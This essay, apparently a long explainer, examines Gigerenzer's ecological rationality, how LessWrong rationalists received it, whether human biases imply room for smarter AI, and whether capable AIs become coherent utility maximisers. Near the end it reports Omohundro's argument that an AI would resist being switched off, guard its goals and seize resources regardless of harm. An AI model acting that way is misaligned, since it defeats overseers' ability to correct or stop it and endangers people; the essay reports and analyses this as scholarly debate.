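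Defenders of the evolutionary account can reply that word problems are a poor test of it. Hoffrage and colleagues distinguish learning frequencies from experience, which humans and other animals do well, from solving a written problem, which also takes reading and arithmetic. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments in which people kept track of how often things occurred without trying to, and in which seven-year-olds did as well as adults. This is good evidence that people have a natural ability to register frequencies, but it doesn't show that they use the same ability when they read "950 out of 9,900", and nearly all the evidence about mammograms comes from people reading.

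### What Yudkowsky took from this research

Yudkowsky's 2003 introduction to Bayes' rule, *Bayes’ Theorem for the curious and bewildered*, opens with the mammography problem and works through the counts to 80 out of 1,030. But he cites Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper, along with two older studies, as evidence that only about 15% of doctors solve the problem, and describes Bayesian reasoning as "inherently difficult for humans". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had argued that such failures are weak evidence about the mind, because experimenters had presented the numbers in an awkward form.

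Yudkowsky does not fully endorse the pessimistic view. He immediately adds "Or so they claim" and promises an explanation that uses "all the human ways of grasping numbers", including natural frequencies. He took Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's practical advice, though he cited them for the weakness they were trying to explain away.

He was less careful with the details. He writes that 46% of doctors solve the version with natural frequencies, but in the 1995 paper that figure is the students' average over 15 problems. By coincidence, the physicians in the later study also scored 46% on the mammography problem. He also says that doctors do "somewhat better" when they read that 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer and 96 out of 1,000 without it test positive. Those are normalised frequencies, which had not helped Lewis and Keren's participants.

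In his 2008 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky relied on another of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments, that natural selection can build complex mental machinery only if nearly every member of the species has the genes for it. He concluded that humans share a common mental design, and that people go wrong when they expect an artificial mind to resemble it. He could consistently accept this argument without accepting their claim about frequencies, because natural selection could have shaped the mind without giving it a mechanism for Bayesian reasoning.

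### A retraction on LessWrong

In 2010 the LessWrong post *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* defended the whole hypothesis. It told readers who admired Bayes' rule that "we're natural frequentists", and that many of the famous biases result from asking questions in a form the brain doesn't use. The post relied on Cosmides and Tooby's figures of 12%, 76% and 92%, and on Gigerenzer's results for overconfidence and the conjunction problem, which is also disputed. It left out the 36% who had solved the clarified version, so changing the format appeared to help more than it had. The post also pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had explained Bayes' theorem with frequencies.

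A commenter replied that Kahneman, Tversky and others disputed Gigerenzer's interpretation, and readers linked to both sides of the 1996 exchange. The author read the papers and then looked up later experiments. In one, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson checked whether people misunderstood the word "and" in conjunction problems. Most people understood it correctly but still made the error, and asking for frequencies made no significant difference.

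The author admitted the mistake, writing, "We aren't natural frequentists." The author now preferred Kahneman's explanation of why frequencies sometimes help, though the question did not seem completely settled. According to a note at the top of the post, its author no longer held its views.

The experiments behind the retraction all dealt with conjunctions, so they could not show why counts help people interpret medical tests. The author was still right to give up the claim about how the mind is built, since the evidence on medical tests doesn't establish it either. But the post also claimed that people reason much better about some problems when they get the numbers as counts, and the replies did not refute that.

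## Did the rationalist community really neglect ecological rationality?

The people around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong became known as rationalists. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had left out Gigerenzer, and some critics think the whole community went on ignoring him. In *Extreme rationality still not that great* (2026), a former organiser of LessWrong events in Saint Petersburg writes that people on the site did talk about opposition to Kahneman and Tversky, "but very little". LessWrong keeps its old posts and comments, so readers can check this claim.

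### Sotala's summary

In the year LessWrong opened, Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor, summarised Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest over German cities in *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*. He began with the site's usual view, that human thought is a "dirty, jury-rigged hack" that barely approximates the laws of probability. He then offered an alternative view, that perfect Bayesian reasoning takes too much computation and the mind makes excellent use of the resources it has. He did not think human reasoning was close to optimal, but he thought the alternative deserved "a bit more attention than it has had here so far". He had found Gigerenzer and Goldstein's article on the required reading list of a university course on heuristics and biases, so at least one teacher of the subject was already presenting both sides.

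Sotala's alternative covers only part of Gigerenzer's claim. If shortcuts are good because computing power is scarce, a mind with more of it should give them up, and Sotala did write that people can't do much better "without upgrading the hardware". Gigerenzer also holds that ignoring information can improve predictions even with unlimited computing power, which the 1996 contest could not show. A reader asked how many problems the contest had covered, and the answer was one. Another reply linked to later studies, but its writer admitted not having read them.

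Apart from the suspicion that the contest was rigged, the main objection in the comments was that the world has changed. One reader cited an article by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that gives three reasons why evolution may have left the brain far from optimal: the brain evolved in a different environment, evolution selects for different things than we value, and it can get stuck on a design that no small change would improve. The reader thought the first reason mattered most, because accurate information is now much easier to get but takes careful analysis to use. Others doubted that the world had changed that much. One suggested that people developed books partly to make up for the brain's weaknesses, in which case the modern environment may suit the mind better than the old one did.

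This is a good discussion of ecological rationality, though nobody used the term. Whether a mental shortcut still works depends on how its current environment compares with the one that shaped it, and that has to be judged separately for each shortcut. The readers argued about the environment as a whole, so they couldn't settle much.

Some readers drew conclusions about AI. One wrote that if a mind without shortcuts needs ten times more processing power to cope with the real world, then computers that merely match the brain's speed will not surpass it. Another expected the first AIs to be jury-rigged like the brain, with biases of their own. That weakens the first argument, because an AI that uses shortcuts doesn't need the extra power.

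### A "curious gap"

In 2011 a LessWrong commenter quoted Stanovich's summary of the "Great Rationality Debate" and said that a quick search had turned up no discussion of it on the site. The commenter called this a "curious gap", given that the two schools were radically opposed on a question central to LessWrong.

The search had missed both Sotala's post and the 2010 post that told readers they were natural frequentists. Still, if someone interested in the debate could overlook them, the posts can't have had much influence.

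The commenter did not support the neglected side. Another reader complained that Cosmides and Tooby had given their students so much help with the medical problem that the results revealed little about unaided reasoning. The commenter agreed, said that the position "seems ridiculous to me", and had hoped somebody could make a plausible case for it. The complaint is fair about the students who filled in a grid of squares, but 76% solved the problem when given only counts. A third reader defended Cosmides and Tooby, pointing out that they had only reopened the question of which mechanisms people use and had never claimed that people reason well about probability in every form.

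### Muehlhauser and the Standard Picture

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2011, read more of this literature than most people on the site. That year he wrote an introduction to the science of rationality that took much of its framework from Stanovich. In this framework, people make errors because they avoid mental effort, lack "mindware" such as probability theory, or have picked up bad mindware. Muehlhauser proposed judging the rationality of beliefs by logic and probability theory, and that of choices by the axioms of choice. He presented Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's work on frequencies as a technique for correcting base-rate neglect, much as Yudkowsky had in his guide to Bayes' rule.

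Muehlhauser defended this standard in a LessWrong discussion in 2012. Another member found Samuels, Stich and the psychologist Steven Pinker more persuasive than the heuristics-and-biases researchers, and gave Pinker's example of the gambler's fallacy. A gambler who expects red after a run of black is wrong, because each roulette spin is independent of the last. Outside casinos, events often depend on what came before, so the same expectation may be right.

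Muehlhauser replied that LessWrong follows the Standard Picture, and that Pinker and Gigerenzer had both missed a distinction between three kinds of model. A normative model is the ideal for judging decisions, a descriptive model describes how people actually decide, and a prescriptive model is advice for bringing their decisions closer to the ideal. In a draft paper, he wrote that neither humans nor machines have the resources to follow the laws of rational choice in every decision. Citing Simon and Gigerenzer, he added that they often do better with simple heuristics.

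Pinker's example doesn't count against the Standard Picture, because probability theory also gives different answers for dependent and independent events. It is a better objection to psychologists who assume that people in an experiment will treat events as independent.

Muehlhauser's concession recommended heuristics as advice but kept probability theory as the standard, which separates him from Gigerenzer. They differ over rules of thumb that predict well but are inconsistent, like the variants of take-the-best that can rank three cities in a circle. At least one of those three judgments must be false. Muehlhauser could recommend such a rule to someone in a hurry, but he would still count the circle as a defect. Gigerenzer would ask whether removing the circle makes the rule more accurate. It may not, because a person who knows that one of the three judgments is wrong doesn't know which,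 and may reverse a correct one.

Muehlhauser and Gigerenzer would also give different advice to someone with unlimited time. Muehlhauser's case for heuristics weakens as knowledge and resources grow, whereas Gigerenzer thinks the simple rule may still be best in an uncertain world. Parpart and colleagues' results favour Muehlhauser here.

### "The Rationality Wars"

The fullest discussion of the dispute itself was Stefan Schubert's 2014 post *The Rationality Wars*, which has the same title as Gigerenzer's later memoir. Schubert called the idea that people are "massively flawed" something of a cornerstone of the community, and asked readers whether they all agreed with it. He linked to five earlier posts on whether particular biases are real, two of them by Sotala, and thought he had probably missed others.

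Schubert sided with Kahneman and Tversky. He argued that they had never doubted that heuristics are often useful, and had only pointed out that heuristics fail in many ordinary situations. In his view, Gigerenzer's results added some nuance, but Gigerenzer's claim that the heuristics are rational in a strong sense was "wildly overblown". He also relied on Stanovich's argument that some intelligent people consistently give the textbook answers, which would be odd if those answers were the wrong standard.

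He did accept one way of defending people against a charge of bias, which is to show that they had evidence the experimenters overlooked. Researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused estimated 23.3%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. But a student's own answer is evidence about other students, like a single ball drawn from an urn. Someone who starts out treating every percentage as equally likely should, after one observation, estimate

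(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 67% if they agreed

(0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 33% if they refused

The first group was close to this. The second was ten points too low, so it gave its own answer somewhat too much weight, even by this generous standard, which assumes students know nothing else about one another.

Schubert then argued that the heuristics-and-biases programme, though usually called pessimistic, is the more optimistic school about how much people can improve. If it is right, people should be able to reason much better than they do, whereas if Gigerenzer is right that they already reason well, it will be hard for them to do much better. Quillette later made a similar point in Stanovich's terms, that Meliorists, who think reasoning is defective and can be improved, have more reason to attempt remedies than Panglossians, who think it is already as it should be.

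This helps to explain why Kahneman and Tversky appealed to people who wanted to become more rational, but it isn't evidence that the two were right. It is also unfair to Gigerenzer, who has spent years teaching doctors to interpret test results and has reported large improvements. He expects improvements to come from changing how people receive information, whereas Schubert was thinking of changes to how people think.

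At the end of the post, Schubert suggested that the dispute was partly about the word "rationality". He wrote that what mattered was whether other mental algorithms are more reliable and effective, and whether people could learn to use them widely. Gigerenzer could have accepted this test, which judges a way of thinking by its results. Applying it would have meant looking at the contests between simple and complex rules, which the post doesn't discuss.

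One reader answered with an imaginary conversation about the Pentium processor, some versions of which divided certain numbers incorrectly. A customer complains that the chip's answer is wrong. Intel replies that the chip is working as its engineers built it, that it gets many other sums right, and that the customer is giving it the wrong problems. Another reader objected that the Pentium was supposed to follow a published standard for arithmetic, and that rationality has no similar standard. The joke works against anyone who thinks that whatever people do must be rational, but using it against Gigerenzer assumes the point in dispute, since he denies that probability theory is the standard for every judgment.

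### Did rationalists come to trust intuition?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, taught reasoning techniques at workshops. *Extreme rationality still not that great* argues that nearly all of these techniques assume conscious thinking is more capable than intuition. In "goal factoring", for instance, people list the purposes an activity serves and then look for easier ways to achieve each one. In one example, a teacher who does this decides to let the students grade each other. The paper suggests that the teacher had probably already thought of this by intuition, and that the brain probably does such searches unconsciously anyway, in scattered moments over a long time.

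The author doesn't test this claim, relying instead on personal experience and that of other organisers in Russia. Some details in the post also count against it. One CFAR technique came from a form of psychotherapy, and rationalists themselves advised doing the calculation, then throwing it away and following your gut. The author asks why anyone should then bother with the calculation, but concedes that it might train intuition. One critic's description of a few techniques isn't enough to tell whether CFAR as a whole treated intuition as helpful.

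Other rationalists did treat intuition as something to train. In *The Craft And The Codex*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that people can refine their intuitions by studying many complicated cases and checking back once someone has solved them. This is closer to recent psychology than the organiser's view that the basic workings of thought are best left alone. In *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, Beucler and De Nys (2026) argue that intuition can be sound and that more deliberation doesn't always help. But their research also suggests that smarter people have better intuitions, and they recommend developing intuitive judgment.

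The organiser's title comes from Alexander's *Extreme Rationality* (2009), which questioned how much formal training adds to a scientifically literate person's ordinary good sense. The newer post goes further and questions whether the biases are real. Its best example is a game in which players must find a rule about sets of three numbers. They learn that 1, 3, 5 fits, guess that the numbers go up in twos, and test the guess only with sets like 2, 4, 6. Every test succeeds, yet the real rule is "any three positive numbers". Psychologists have called this confirmation bias, and Yudkowsky used the game to teach people to look for examples that their theory forbids.

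The organiser takes the reply from the psychologists Klayman and Ha. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the true rule covers 10 of them, and a player's guess also covers 10, of which 5 are correct. Testing a case that fits the guess has a 5 in 10 chance of exposing the mistake, while testing one that doesn't fit has only a 5 in 990 chance. The players' strategy of testing cases that fit their guess is therefore good when true rules are rare and specific, as the organiser thinks they usually are. In the game, the true rule covers everything the guess covers and much more, so the strategy can never expose the mistake. This is an ecological explanation of a famous bias, but it doesn't justify becoming certain after three successes.

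A reader who had only skimmed the post replied that rationality in LessWrong's sense is mostly useful for ambitious and confusing projects, for disruptions such as covid, and for taking part in public debate. This reply defends deliberate methods by Gigerenzer's own standard, because it names the environments they suit. The defense is plausible, because people in a new situation have had little experience on which to base their intuitions.

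### Ignorance, delay or rejection?

The rationalist community was aware of ecological rationality from 2009 onwards. Sotala, Muehlhauser and Schubert all knew Gigerenzer's work, and Muehlhauser and Schubert gave respectable reasons for rejecting his standard of rationality. Both men drew on Stanovich's work.

The discussion did come late for the arguments about AI, because Yudkowsky had already published his chapters. Sotala's readers speculated about what shortcuts might mean for future machines, but neither they nor Schubert's readers checked which of the published arguments depended on the older picture of the mind.

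The rejection was also incomplete. Rationalists argued at length about norms and about whether errors disappear when people see frequencies, where Gigerenzer's case is weaker than his supporters believed. The finding that simple rules can predict new cases better than regression had been in print since 1999, but neither Sotala's post nor Schubert's mentions overfitting. Someone who learned about Gigerenzer from LessWrong in those years would have known that he disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about rationality, but could easily have missed his best evidence.

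## Do human biases show that much smarter minds are possible?

Some early AI risk writers used the catalogue of human errors as evidence about machines as well as people. If people reason badly, something else might reason far better. Headroom is the distance between human intelligence and the best that is possible. Without a lot of it, AI might match people but never leave them far behind, and the fear of superintelligence would lose much of its force. One argument for headroom starts from bias:

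1. Humans make systematic errors in reasoning.
2. These errors come from a hasty or outdated design.
3. A designed mind could lack them.
4. So intelligence well above the human level is possible.

Both schools accept the first premise, at least for some errors, but they disagree about the second.

### Who made the argument?

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) made the argument most fully. Sotala, who had summarised Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest for LessWrong three years earlier, listed "human handicaps" among the reasons a digital mind might outdo people. He wrote that a mind "immune to such biases would reason more reliably than we do", and that it might also exploit human biases. To show that the errors are harmful, he cited Stanovich on bad investments, false convictions and scams big enough to crash a national economy.

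Sotala knew the second premise was doubtful. Citing Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus*, he accepted that some biases may come from methods that "do the best possible job given human computational resources". He thought a digital mind could still overcome most biases by rewriting its methods to suit its environment or its growing computing power. LessWrong's wiki entry on AI advantages repeats both the argument and the concession.

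But Gigerenzer and Brighton's case for heuristics rests only partly on scarce computing power. They also argue that a simple rule can predict better when data are scarce, and in those cases faster hardware would help a digital mind only a little.

Other writers put less weight on bias. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2012, lists improved rationality as one of several advantages that machines could have. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, and freedom from bias isn't one of them. The closest is the ability to add new mental modules. Bostrom writes that people have specialised machinery for vision and language but have to use "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering or computer programming.

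In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson says that people who argue AI could suddenly take over cite four facts, including human biases, as evidence for a powerful, undiscovered way of designing minds. He replies that many so-called biases are useful adaptations to social life, and that very smart AI will probably still have many biases. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

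### Is the shortcut already the best one available?

Computer scientists had an answer to the second premise before anyone on LessWrong used it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared several things "rational" could mean for a machine. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No such agent can exist outside trivial environments, because finding the best action takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds that action, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. An agent could instead work out the ideal amount of thinking before each decision, but that is often harder than making the decision.

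Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better in the same environment. A machine can always meet this standard, because the standard only compares programs the machine can run.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. For a particular brain in a particular situation, the best heuristic is the one that maximises

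expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and effort

and the comparison covers only heuristics the brain can run. People don't have to solve this problem themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it for most everyday decisions, often by settling on a simple rule. Such a rule can make systematic errors and still be the best available, if every way of avoiding the errors would cost more than they do.

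### Anchoring as an early stop

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's estimates stayed too close to an arbitrary number. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, explains this as a search that stops early. People start from a number that comes to mind and repeatedly consider small changes to it. They are more likely to accept a change if the new value seems more probable than the old one. With enough steps, the starting number would no longer affect the estimate. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps is small, and the estimate stays biased towards the starting number.

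A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A woman wants to know the temperature at which water boils on Mount Everest. She starts from 100°C, the boiling point at sea level, and with unlimited time she would settle on 68°C, which is 32 degrees lower. Each step halves the remaining error, and she considers a step worth the time if it makes her answer at least 3 degrees more accurate.

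| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

She does best to stop after three steps and answer 72°C. A psychologist would find that she adjusts too little. But training her out of this bias, so that she took six steps, would leave her worse off: her error would fall to half a degree, but her total penalty for error and steps would rise from 13 to 18.5.

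Suppose a machine uses the same method but thinks ten times as fast, so that each step costs 0.3. It does best with six steps, for a total cost of 2.3. Its answer is less biased than hers, but about three quarters of its advantage comes from taking the same three steps faster. If it stopped after three steps, as she does, its error would be the same as hers and its total cost would be 4.9.

This reply shows that biases don't imply bad design, but it doesn't show that humans are near the limit of intelligence. Bounded optimality compares programs that run on the same machine, and a better machine can run better programs. Sotala partly anticipated this point when he listed overcoming biases among the advantages that better hardware would strengthen.

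### How good is the evidence about people?

The theory predicts that people will adjust further when errors matter more and less when time is more valuable. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people chose the anchor or the experimenters supplied it. Earlier studies that Lieder reviews found that time pressure, distraction and alcohol all reduce adjustment. In those studies, paying people for accuracy usually helped when they had generated the anchor themselves but typically failed when they had not. One set of experiments found that motivation helped only if people knew which way to adjust, which fits the idea that people weigh effort against its likely benefit.

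The theory is less convincing about why people start from the number they are given. In conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for choosing 65, so it makes sense to treat the number as a clue. But a number from a wheel of fortune is unrelated to the quantity, so people who start from it are at best following a conversational habit that fails in this experiment.

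Researchers also have a lot of freedom in building such models, because they choose which mental operations to allow and how much time or effort each one takes. If the predictions fail, they are supposed to revise these assumptions and try again. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a tool for building models, not a fully worked-out theory of the mind, and write that it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal.

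One finding they cite counts against the word "hasty" in the second premise. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, researchers can calculate the best time to stop looking and answer. People kept gathering evidence past that point.

### Why evolution may have left room

Sandberg and Bostrom's article on evolution, which one of Sotala's readers had cited in 2009, offers a way to rescue the second premise for particular biases. Its "evolutionary heuristic" is to ask, of any proposed human enhancement, why evolution hasn't already made the change if it would be an improvement. There are three kinds of good answer.

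The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a heavier burden when food was scarce. A mental shortcut that made sense then may now give up too much accuracy to save effort.

Evolution may also have selected for something other than what people value. Sotala describes a theory that people are biased to expect success because their confidence persuades others to become allies. If this is right, the bias helps people but makes their beliefs less accurate. A mind that didn't need allies could drop the bias without extra computing power, so this kind of bias probably supports the headroom argument best. But an AI that has to bargain with people or other AIs might gain from overconfidence too.

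Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design, because it works by small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless. Lieder and Griffiths say that the mind's basic operations may not include applying Bayes' theorem, for example, though a pocket calculator can do it.

The boiling-point example shows how much such a missed design could help. Suppose another method removes three quarters of the remaining error at each step, and each step still takes 3 units of time. The woman would then do best to stop after two steps, with an error of 2 degrees. Her error and time would add up to 8 instead of 13, a large improvement without faster hardware. But the psychologist could not have inferred that a better method existed from her original error of 4 degrees, because that error would be the same either way.

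Lieder and Griffiths accept that nobody should expect human heuristics to be perfect, because evolution and learning have limited information too. But the headroom argument treats all biases alike, and Sandberg and Bostrom's question still has to be answered separately for each one.

### Could any mind do without shortcuts?

The third premise, that a designed mind could lack these errors, is true of some of them. For example, a machine's estimate need not start from a number spun on a wheel of fortune. But the premise is false if it means that a designed mind could have no systematic errors at all.

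Lieder points out that the work needed for exact reasoning grows exponentially with the number of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, which a computer can check quickly. Three hundred can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Sotala cites an estimate that the laws of physics limit a one-kilogram computer to about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. At one combination per operation, it would need about 2 × 10⁴⁰ seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Many problems have a structure that makes it unnecessary to check every combination, but a mind that handles all kinds of problems will need approximations for some of them and will make errors as a result.

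A reader told Sotala in 2009 that the first AIs would be jury-rigged like the brain and have biases of their own. That prediction and Hanson's about very smart AI were therefore better supported than the expectation that machines would be free of bias. Neither prediction implies a limit on how intelligent such an AI could be.

### Speed, memory and copying

The better arguments that much smarter minds are possible compare brains with computers and don't rely on human bias. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, and between electronic processors at up to the speed of light. People can hold only four or five items in working memory. Software can be copied as many times as there is hardware to run it, and at the end of each hour a billion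 copies could share everything that any of them had learned.

A firing neuron and a processor cycle don't do the same work, so the ratio of ten million doesn't mean machines could think ten million times as fast. But even a resource-rational human mind would have these limits, so the argument works whichever school is right about heuristics.

*Superintelligence* also has an argument from timing. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. If intelligence rose gradually and civilisation began soon after it passed some threshold, humans are probably still near that threshold. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum,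 but it doesn't show how far above the threshold the maximum is.

Whether much smarter minds are possible is also a separate question from how quickly AI could reach that level. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad expects the same to happen in AI research, which would slow any feedback loop in which AI improves itself. He says this is compatible with artificial agents having greater intelligence and memory than people, so the slowdown would delay a much smarter mind without ruling it out.

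### What AI had done by late 2026

By late 2026, there was direct evidence from mathematics that human ability is not the upper limit. In *The Mathocalypse*, from October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Specialists had tried to solve these problems for decades, so machines have already done better than the best people on some of the hardest tasks people have set themselves.

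This doesn't yet extend to everything. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

On Gigerenzer's account, smarter minds would have the most room to outperform humans in mathematics. A mathematician has all the information a proof requires, and no noise obscures the answer, so more thinking can keep helping. In forecasting, no amount of thinking can replace missing data or remove chance. DeepMind's hurricane model has beaten the official forecasts, but a storm's path five days ahead is still uncertain.

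These successes support the headroom argument's conclusion but are little evidence for its premises about bias. AI systems have the speed, memory and ease of copying that Bostrom had listed, and they train on far more text than anyone could read. Any of these could explain the proofs. Freedom from bias is a less likely explanation, since researchers have found many familiar human biases in language models.

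One result also suggests that good shortcuts played a part. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Finding it must have meant ignoring nearly all the possibilities and looking in the right place, which is what Gigerenzer says a good heuristic does.

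The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture even limits how much better a smarter mind could do. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding solutions guaranteed to be even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. If they are right, even a superintelligence can't quickly guarantee better approximations on these problems, though it might do better on the cases it actually meets.

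A proper test of the bias premise would compare two AI systems with the same computing power and training data, one of them altered to remove a particular bias. If the altered system solved more problems in the same time, the bias had reduced performance, and if it solved fewer, the bias was part of a useful shortcut.

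## Do more capable reasoners become more coherent?

The early AI risk writers wanted to predict what a very capable AI would do without knowing how anyone would build it. They argued that if inconsistent preferences lead to losses, a capable enough AI should get rid of them and become coherent, and decision theory would then describe its behaviour. Gigerenzer's school disputes that inconsistent preferences lead to losses, because its researchers found very little evidence that incoherence harms people.

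### A shopper who goes round in circles

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs will end up as expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro said that any other agent can lose resources without gaining anything it values. His example was a person with circular preferences among three cities, who would keep driving from one to the next for ever.

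A rule that looks sensible can produce such a circle. Suppose a shopper takes the cheaper of two items when their quality differs by 5 points or less, and the better one otherwise.

| Item | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $30 |
| B | 55 | $20 |
| C | 50 | $10 |

She prefers B to A because they are close in quality and B is cheaper. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But A is 10 points better than C, so she prefers A to C.

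Now suppose she has ordered A, will pay on delivery, and can change her order for a $1 fee. She switches to B, which saves $10, and then to C, which saves another $10. Following her rule, she then switches from C to A, because the difference in quality is now large enough for her to ignore the price. She has paid $3 in fees and is back where she started. Ten rounds would cost her $30, as much as A. Economists call someone in this position a money pump.

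Like take-the-best, her rule never adds the cues together. A shopper who gave each item a single score could not keep switching between items in a cycle. If the score were quality minus price, the items would get 30, 35 and 40, and she would order C and stop.

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* traces the argument to both Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has put it more cautiously, saying that people should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in a highly optimised AI, because whatever process improved the AI should have found any flaw that people can spot. This version allows for inconsistencies that are too hard for people to find.

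Omohundro concluded from the argument that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. He also concluded that the robot would protect its goals from change and acquire resources regardless of whom it hurt.

### Does incoherence cost people anything?

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviewed over 100 studies of circular preferences and found no money pumps. It also covered 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers lottery A to lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. He then swaps it for A, which she prefers, and buys A back for $3. She has lost her $2 and has no ticket.

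Only four of the 1,036 articles tested whether preference reversals left people worse off. In one of these experiments, traders repeatedly exploited the reversals, and the share of choices showing a reversal fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

Arkes and colleagues found little more evidence of harm from incoherence in the literature on framing, where people change their choice when the same options are worded differently. A few studies of negotiation measured harm indirectly, through students' course grades. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one was worth a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction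 rule, much as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had done with real money.

People with more consistent beliefs may not have more accurate ones. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked more than 120 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule, and whether the estimates matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

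That result is a reason not to treat coherence as a sign of good judgment, but it doesn't undermine Omohundro's argument. He claimed that incoherence leads to avoidable losses, which can be true even if coherent people are often wrong. Most of the studies that Arkes and colleagues reviewed did not measure costs, but four studies of preference reversals did, and their results support his claim. Participants lost money when someone exploited their inconsistencies, and in most of the experiments they soon became more consistent.

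### How strong would the pressure on an AI be?

Omohundro had an answer to the ecological objection before the review was done. He said that markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. The shopper could follow her rule for years without being exploited, because few shops would think of charging her for a series of trades that ended where it began. An AI that could inspect and rewrite its own design would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. So would its rivals, if they could automatically search its behaviour for inconsistencies. We can learn little about an AI in either situation from evidence about ordinary people.

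However, he added that the AI would do this only if it was "not too expensive". *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post, objects that an agent others could exploit in theory may not lose much in practice. It also suggests that an AI with a limited understanding of itself might think it too dangerous to turn its goals into a utility function, since it could permanently lose some of its values.

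Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that full coherence is out of reach for any mind or machine. Ranking the ten websites that existed in 1992 by comparing every pair took 45 comparisons. By 2016 there were over a billion websites, and the same method would take around 10¹⁸. This example is not very convincing, because an AI could instead give each website a score, which would take only about a billion scores and guarantee a consistent ranking. His point about beliefs is harder to answer. Checking that the probabilities in a large network of beliefs are consistent is NP-hard, so even a superintelligence would probably have some incoherent beliefs.

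Agents also have easier ways to avoid exploitation than becoming coherent. The shopper could refuse to pay for anything she has already given up. She would lose $2 instead of paying to trade in circles for ever, but her preferences would still be circular. Competition could therefore produce AIs that are hard to exploit but don't maximise expected utility.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more rigorous version of this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the name EJT. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems prove an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them proves the claim.

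The best-known coherence theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's choices fit some utility function exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. Losses play no part in the theorem. Stories like the shopper's are meant to show that breaking the axioms leads to losses, but they rely on additional assumptions.

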